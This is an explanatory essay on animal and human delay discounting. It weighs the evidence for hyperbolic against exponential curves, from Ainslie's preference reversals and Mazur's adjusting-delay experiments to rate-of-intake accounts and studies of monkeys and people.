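The 1981 reversals are strong evidence against one exponential curve applied to both meals, but many other curves predict them. With these two meals, the reciprocal A/D puts the crossover at 4 seconds, and A/√D puts it at 1.3 seconds. Laibson's quasi-hyperbolic curve can also produce a reversal once the smaller meal is no longer immediate. Picoeconomics therefore overstates the result by presenting it as a demonstration that the hyperbolic shape of the discount curve is "elementary", meaning a basic property of motivation with a long evolutionary history.

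Ainslie and Herrnstein place the reversals between 0.01 and 8 seconds, a range that includes all of these crossovers. It also extends past the 4-second limit for a hyperbola in which value is proportional to amount. A switch past that limit would not necessarily refute the hyperbola, since the bird may value 4 seconds of grain less than twice as much as 2 seconds.

Green and Joel Myerson pointed out in 1996 that exponential curves can also cross if the rate of decline depends on the size of the reward. Suppose k is 0.35 per second for the smaller meal and 0.25 for the larger one. At T = 0 the meals are worth 2 and 1.47, so the bird takes the smaller. As T increases, the smaller meal loses value faster, and the bird prefers the larger one from just after T = 3. This crossover is almost the same as under the hyperbola with k = 1, although each meal loses a constant proportion of its value every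 second.

The assumption is plausible, because people discount small sums of money more steeply than large ones. The evidence from birds is mixed and seems to depend on the procedure. In *Discounting of delayed food rewards in pigeons and rats* (2004), Green, Myerson and colleagues found no reliable effect of amount in either species. Their pigeons may have had too little opportunity to compare small and large meals. Behaviorist Book Club, a website that summarises research for behaviour analysts, describes a 2019 experiment that made the comparison easier by using both 8-pellet and 32-pellet meals within a session. The amount still made no difference to how steeply the pigeons discounted.

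Both of these experiments used an adjusting-amount procedure, in which the experimenter changes the size of one meal until the bird chooses both options equally often. Experiments with concurrent chains, the two-stage procedure, have found the opposite result. Grace, Sargisson and White reported in 2012 that a large meal lost value more slowly than a small one for pigeons. *A Magnitude Effect in Temporal Discounting with Hens* replicated this with hens, which chose between 1 second of food after a 2-second delay and 4.5 seconds of food after a 28-second delay. But as with Green and Snyderman's results, contextual-choice theory offers another explanation. The timing of the procedure could produce the effect even if amount doesn't affect the discount rate.

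The 1981 birds made single choices, so the adjusting-amount results are probably the better guide to their behaviour. Those results make exponential curves with different rates a possible but unlikely explanation for the reversals. However, several other curves cross as the hyperbolas do. They differ in where they cross as the amounts and delays change, so an experimenter has to find the indifference points to choose between them.

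## How did Mazur measure the curve, and has the hyperbola held up?

In 1987 James Mazur published a method for finding indifference points. The pigeon's choices adjusted one of the delays until the bird chose both meals about equally often. Holt (2009), in *Temporal Discounting*, notes that preference reversals do little to constrain the form of the curve. An indifference point constrains it more, because an equation has to give the two meals the same value at exactly that pair of delays.

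Mazur compared the hyperbola with the exponential and with the reciprocal, A/D, which gives any immediate meal an infinite value. A bird that valued food by the reciprocal would choose a single grain now over a full tray a second later.

### Letting the pigeon set the delay

Mazur's four pigeons chose between 2 seconds of grain after a fixed "standard" delay and 6 seconds of grain after an adjusting delay. Holt lists standard delays of 0, 1, 2, 6, 10, 12, 14 and 20 seconds, but Hanna and Blackman give the range as 0 to 14 seconds in *Choice between differing delays and durations of reinforcement*. Each standard delay was a separate condition and produced its own indifference point.

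*Local analysis of behaviour in the adjusting-delay task* (Cardinal, Daw and colleagues, 2002) explains that trials in this procedure usually come in blocks of four. The first two are forced trials, which each offer only one option, so that the animal experiences both current delays. The next two are free trials, which offer both. The adjusting delay gets longer if the animal takes the larger meal on both free trials, gets shorter if it takes the smaller meal on both, and stays the same if it takes one of each. According to Holt, Mazur changed the delay in steps of 1 second.

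Suppose a pigeon discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, the standard delay is 2 seconds and the adjusting delay starts at 4. The smaller meal is worth 2/3, or 0.67, and the larger one 6/5, or 1.2. The bird keeps taking the larger meal, so the adjusting delay grows a second at a time to 8 seconds, where both meals are worth 0.67. If the delay reaches 9, the larger meal is worth 0.6, so the bird takes the smaller one and the delay comes back down. The adjusting delay stays around 8 seconds, and its average is the indifference point.

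Mazur's pigeons would choose one meal consistently and then abruptly switch to the other, so the adjusting delay swung widely at first and settled only over many sessions. Experimenters use different criteria to decide when it has settled. Hanna and Blackman, who used a close variant of Mazur's procedure with 12 pigeons, ran 40 sessions and checked the average delay in each half-session of the last ten. If those averages differed by more than 10 seconds or were still drifting, the bird got ten more sessions. They then took the mean of the last 20 sessions as the indifference point.

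### Three curves, three lines

Call the standard delay D1 and the adjusting delay at indifference D2. Each equation predicts how D2 should change with D1. Under the hyperbola, the two meals are equal in value when

2/(1 + k·D1) = 6/(1 + k·D2), so D2 = 3·D1 + 2/k.

Under the exponential, they are equal when

2·exp(−k·D1) = 6·exp(−k·D2), so D2 = D1 + ln(3)/k.

The reciprocal gives 2/D1 = 6/D2, so D2 = 3·D1. All three predictions are straight lines, but the exponential's has a different slope from the other two. *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* uses the same slopes to identify a simulated learner's discount curve.

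The table gives the predicted indifference points in seconds, with k set at 1 for the hyperbola and 0.55 for the exponential so that the two agree at zero delay.

| Standard delay, D1 | D2, hyperbola | D2, exponential | D2, reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| 6 | 20 | 8 | 18 |
| 10 | 32 | 12 | 30 |
| 14 | 44 | 16 | 42 |

According to Hanna and Blackman, the birds' delays to the larger meal were about two to three times the delays to the smaller one. The exponential can't produce that pattern with any single k. If we choose k so that D2 is 35 seconds when D1 is 14, two and a half times as long, then D2 has to be 23 seconds when D1 is 2, more than eleven times as long.

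The hyperbola and the reciprocal are harder to distinguish, because their lines are parallel and only 2/k seconds apart. They differ most clearly when the smaller meal comes without delay, where the reciprocal predicts that a bird will not wait at all for the larger meal. Holt reports that the hyperbola described Mazur's data better than either rival.

The plain hyperbola does not fit perfectly, though. With amounts of 2 and 6 seconds, it predicts that D2 will always be more than three times D1, but the birds' delays were somewhat shorter. The simplest fix is to assume that three times as much grain is worth less than three times as much to a pigeon. If it is worth 2.2 times as much and k is 1, the hyperbola predicts delays of 5.6 seconds when D1 is 2 and 32 seconds when D1 is 14, both within the range that Hanna and Blackman describe. But the 2.2 is another number that has to be estimated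 from the data. Mazur's results are stronger evidence for a slope well above 1 than for the exact equation.

Even the slope leaves the exponential one way out. If each amount has its own discount rate, as Green and Myerson suggested for preference reversals, the exponential line becomes

D2 = (k1/k2)·D1 + ln(3)/k2

where k1 is the rate for the smaller meal and k2 the rate for the larger. Its slope is above 1 whenever the smaller meal loses value faster. An experiment with only one pair of amounts cannot rule this out.

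### Later tests in pigeons and rats

Mazur and Biondi (2009), in *Delay-amount tradeoffs in choices by pigeons and rats*, gave the animals choices between one and two reinforcements, one and three, and two and three. If value is proportional to amount, the hyperbola predicts slopes of 2, 3 and 1.5, while an exponential with a single k predicts a slope of 1 for all three pairs. In both species the slopes depended on the ratio of the amounts, as the hyperbola predicts.

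An exponential could match those predicted slopes only if its discount rate were inversely proportional to amount, so that three pellets lost value at a third of the rate of one. An effect that large should be easy to detect, but Green and colleagues had found no reliable effect of amount in either species, and a simple hyperbola described discounting in both. The two experiments together make a much better case against the exponential than either does alone.

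The lines also give an estimate of k, because under the hyperbola they cross the vertical axis at (r − 1)/k, where r is the ratio of the amounts. From these intercepts, Mazur and Biondi estimated that food may lose value four or five times more slowly for rats than for pigeons. In the earlier *Tradeoffs among delay, rate, and amount of reinforcement* (2000), Mazur had estimated the difference at three or four times, and his estimates of k for pigeons were similar to those from other pigeon experiments.

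All this assumes that animals notice the adjusting delay, and Cardinal and colleagues found that some may not. Over 80 sessions, eight rats chose between one sugar pellet immediately and two after an adjusting delay. The delays for individual rats drifted across most of the permitted range, and the rats were no less likely to choose two pellets when the wait was long. The group's average delay still stayed between about 10 and 15 seconds, which looks like an indifference point. In computer simulations, a fixed preference for one lever produced some of the effects that researchers usually attribute to delay.

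A stable average is therefore weak evidence of indifference, but Mazur's argument depends on how the averages change between conditions. A pigeon that ignored the adjusting delay might still choose the larger meal more often when the standard delay was long, which would raise the adjusting delay. That behavior would not explain a rise along a line whose slope depends on the ratio of the amounts.

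Another check is to fix the delay and adjust the amount. Green, Myerson and colleagues did this with pigeons in *Do adjusting-amount and adjusting-delay procedures produce equivalent estimates of subjective value* (2007). Suppose the experimenter adjusts the number of immediate pellets and finds that a bird is indifferent between 8 pellets now and 32 after 10 seconds. If the experimenter then fixes the amounts at 8 and 32 and adjusts the delay, the delay should settle near 10 seconds. They ran this test in both directions, using each bird's own indifference points, and found no systematic difference in k. The hyperbola described behaviour well under both procedures, so the curve is unlikely to be a by-product of adjusting the delay.

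Indifference points carry over less well to the two-stage concurrent-chains procedure. Hanna and Blackman first offered each pigeon a choice between 2 seconds of grain after a 4-second delay and 4 seconds of grain after a longer delay, and found the longer delay at which the bird was indifferent. These delays ranged from 9 to 17 seconds. They then fixed each bird's longer delay at that value and moved the birds to concurrent chains, where eight of the 12 consistently preferred one key. Mazur's equation can therefore describe single choices accurately but fail to predict how a bird divides its pecks.

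### Discounting or rate of intake?

A pigeon could produce Mazur's lines without discounting anything. Suppose that it compares how much food each option gives per second, and that every choice carries a fixed extra time c in addition to the delay. The rate of intake is

A/(c + D) = (1/c) · A/(1 + D/c).

The factor 1/c is the same for both options, so it doesn't affect the choice. Removing it leaves the hyperbola with k = 1/c. A bird with a k of 0.2 per second would be adding 5 seconds to each delay. The biologists Melissa Bateson and Alex Kacelnik explored explanations of this kind, in which animals maximise their rate of intake over a short period.

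The rate explanation works only if the extra time animals count includes more than the time spent eating but leaves out much of the wait between eating and the next choice. If the bird adds only eating time, 2 seconds for the smaller meal and 6 for the larger, the algebra gives D2 = 3·D1, the same line as the reciprocal. If it counts the whole trial, it should always choose the larger meal in most experiments, because experimenters usually lengthen the wait after the quicker meal so that every trial takes the same time. In a 40-second trial, for example, the larger meal gives more food per second whatever the delays.

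The usual discounting curve may arise partly because animals don't fully account for the wait between getting food and the next choice. Blanchard, Pearson and Hayden argued this in 2013 from experiments with monkeys. Kane, Bornstein and colleagues (2019), in *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks*, describe evidence that animals discounted less when experimenters signalled the length of that wait or put a small reward at the end of it. If the curve were entirely due to the falling value of delayed food, making the later wait more noticeable should not change it.

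But Kane and colleagues' own rats did not overlook the wait after each reward. Each time they pressed a lever they got less sugar water, and they could leave at any time for a replenished supply on the other side, after a travel delay. When the wait after each reward rose from 3 to 12 seconds, the rats left about 1.4 presses earlier, as they should if they were taking it into account. If they had been underestimating the wait, they should also have overstayed by more in the 12-second condition than in the 3-second one, but Kane and colleagues found no reliable difference.

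The position of a delay still mattered. In another experiment each press took 15 seconds in total, and moving 3 of those seconds from after the reward to before it made the rats leave about 2.3 presses earlier. Their rate of intake was the same in both conditions, so the change fits discounting rather than a simple rate explanation. The curve that best fitted the rats across tasks combined one discount rate for the short term with another for the long term, and it fitted better than Mazur's.

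Mazur tested a different part of c in *Effects of pre-trial response requirements on self-control choices by rats and pigeons* (2012) by making animals respond either once or 40 times before each trial. If c includes the time it takes to reach the choice, more work beforehand should make animals more willing to wait. When one meal is three times as large as the other, another 10 seconds of work should add 20 seconds to the indifference point. The rats did accept longer delays after more work, particularly in the adjusting-delay part of the experiment, but the pigeons showed no consistent effect. So the pigeons were probably not calculating intake over the whole cycle from one choice to the next, though they could have been calculating it over a shorter period.

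There is also some doubt about what the pigeons' curve measures. In these experiments a light often stays on during the delay, and it becomes a conditioned reinforcer, a signal that reinforces behaviour because food has followed it. In *Choice, delay, probability, and conditioned reinforcement* (1997), Mazur argued that his equation gives the strength of this signal as a reinforcer, which falls the longer the animal spends with the signal before food arrives. If he is right, D is the time spent with the signal. This would help explain why the wait after a meal counts for less, since the light is off by then.

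The shape of the curve cannot show whether the animals were discounting delayed food or responding to their rate of intake, because both lead to the same equation. Kane and colleagues' experiments are good evidence against complete neglect of the later wait, but they tested foraging rats, not pigeons. A short-term rate calculation could still explain Mazur's original results.

### Exponents, monkeys and people

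Several researchers have added an exponent to the hyperbola. Myerson and Green's version is V = A/(1 + kD)^s. The curve is flatter than the simple hyperbola when s is below 1 and steeper when s is above 1. For example, if k is 1 and the delay is 8 seconds, a reward keeps a ninth of its value when s is 1 and a third when s is 0.5. Loewenstein and Prelec's general form, which Holt describes, replaces s with b/k, where b is a second constant. This form equals the simple hyperbola when b equals k, and approaches the exponential as k approaches zero.

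In choices between two meals, Myerson and Green's exponent is hard to distinguish from a change in how the animal values amount. Raising every value to the same positive power keeps the options in the same order, so A/(1 + kD)^s predicts the same choices as A^(1/s)/(1 + kD). For meals of 2 and 6 seconds, the slope of the line becomes 3^(1/s), which is 2.5 when s is about 1.2. The line would be the same if s were 1 and tripling the food multiplied its value to the pigeon by 2.5.

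In Rachlin's version, V = A/(1 + kD^s), the exponent applies only to the delay, so the indifference line is curved unless s is 1. Mazur tried an exponent for delay with rats in *Rats’ choices between one and two delayed reinforcers*, but it did not appreciably improve the predictions. The simple hyperbola described the results well, unlike the exponential and reciprocal equations.

The clearest result against the hyperbola comes from a study of three monkeys. In *Ventral striatum supports Methylphenidate therapeutic effects on impulsive choices*, Martinez, Pasquereau and colleagues (2020) offered them 0.12 mL of apple juice immediately or 0.28 mL after a delay of up to 9 or 12 seconds. The exponential fitted better than the hyperbola in 85% of cases, but the margin was small. On a measure of fit where lower is better, the median scores were 306 for the exponential and 311 for the hyperbola.

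This is weaker evidence against the hyperbola than it seems from the 85% figure. The smaller reward was always immediate, so the experiment could not measure the slope of an indifference line. Trials also ended 0.8 seconds after the juice, whichever reward the monkey chose, so taking the smaller one brought the next trial sooner. With this timing, waiting more than roughly 5 to 7 seconds for the larger reward would have lowered a monkey's juice intake per minute. The three monkeys' indifference points, estimated from the fitted curves, were about 4, 5 and 8 seconds, so some of the apparent discounting may have been a sensible response to the schedule.

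Researchers still routinely use Mazur's equation with animals. *Impulsive Choices Emerge When the Anterior Cingulate Cortex Fails*, from 2024, fitted it to rats' choices at delays from 0 to 16 seconds to estimate their rate of discounting. Fitting only this equation does not test it against the alternatives.

The standard tasks for measuring discounting in people also grew out of work with rats and pigeons, according to *Framing as a mechanism to overcome the temptation of bad habits* (Wang and Monterosso, 2025). A typical task asks whether someone would prefer $100 now or $200 in six months, then raises or lowers the immediate sum until the two seem equal. Holt reports that the hyperbola describes such choices better than the exponential in children, students and older adults, though the money is usually hypothetical. In 1986, Alexandra Logue and colleagues ran a closer equivalent of the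 pigeon experiment with adults, using points that could later be exchanged for money. The participants mostly chose the larger, later reward. Points are a poor substitute for grain, because people can't spend them during the session and getting them a few seconds sooner is worth almost nothing. The task can also change the curve. In *Humans Can Adopt Optimal Discounting Strategy under Real-Time Constraints* (2006), waiting for a reward left people less time for later choices, and most of them discounted exponentially, which was the most profitable strategy.
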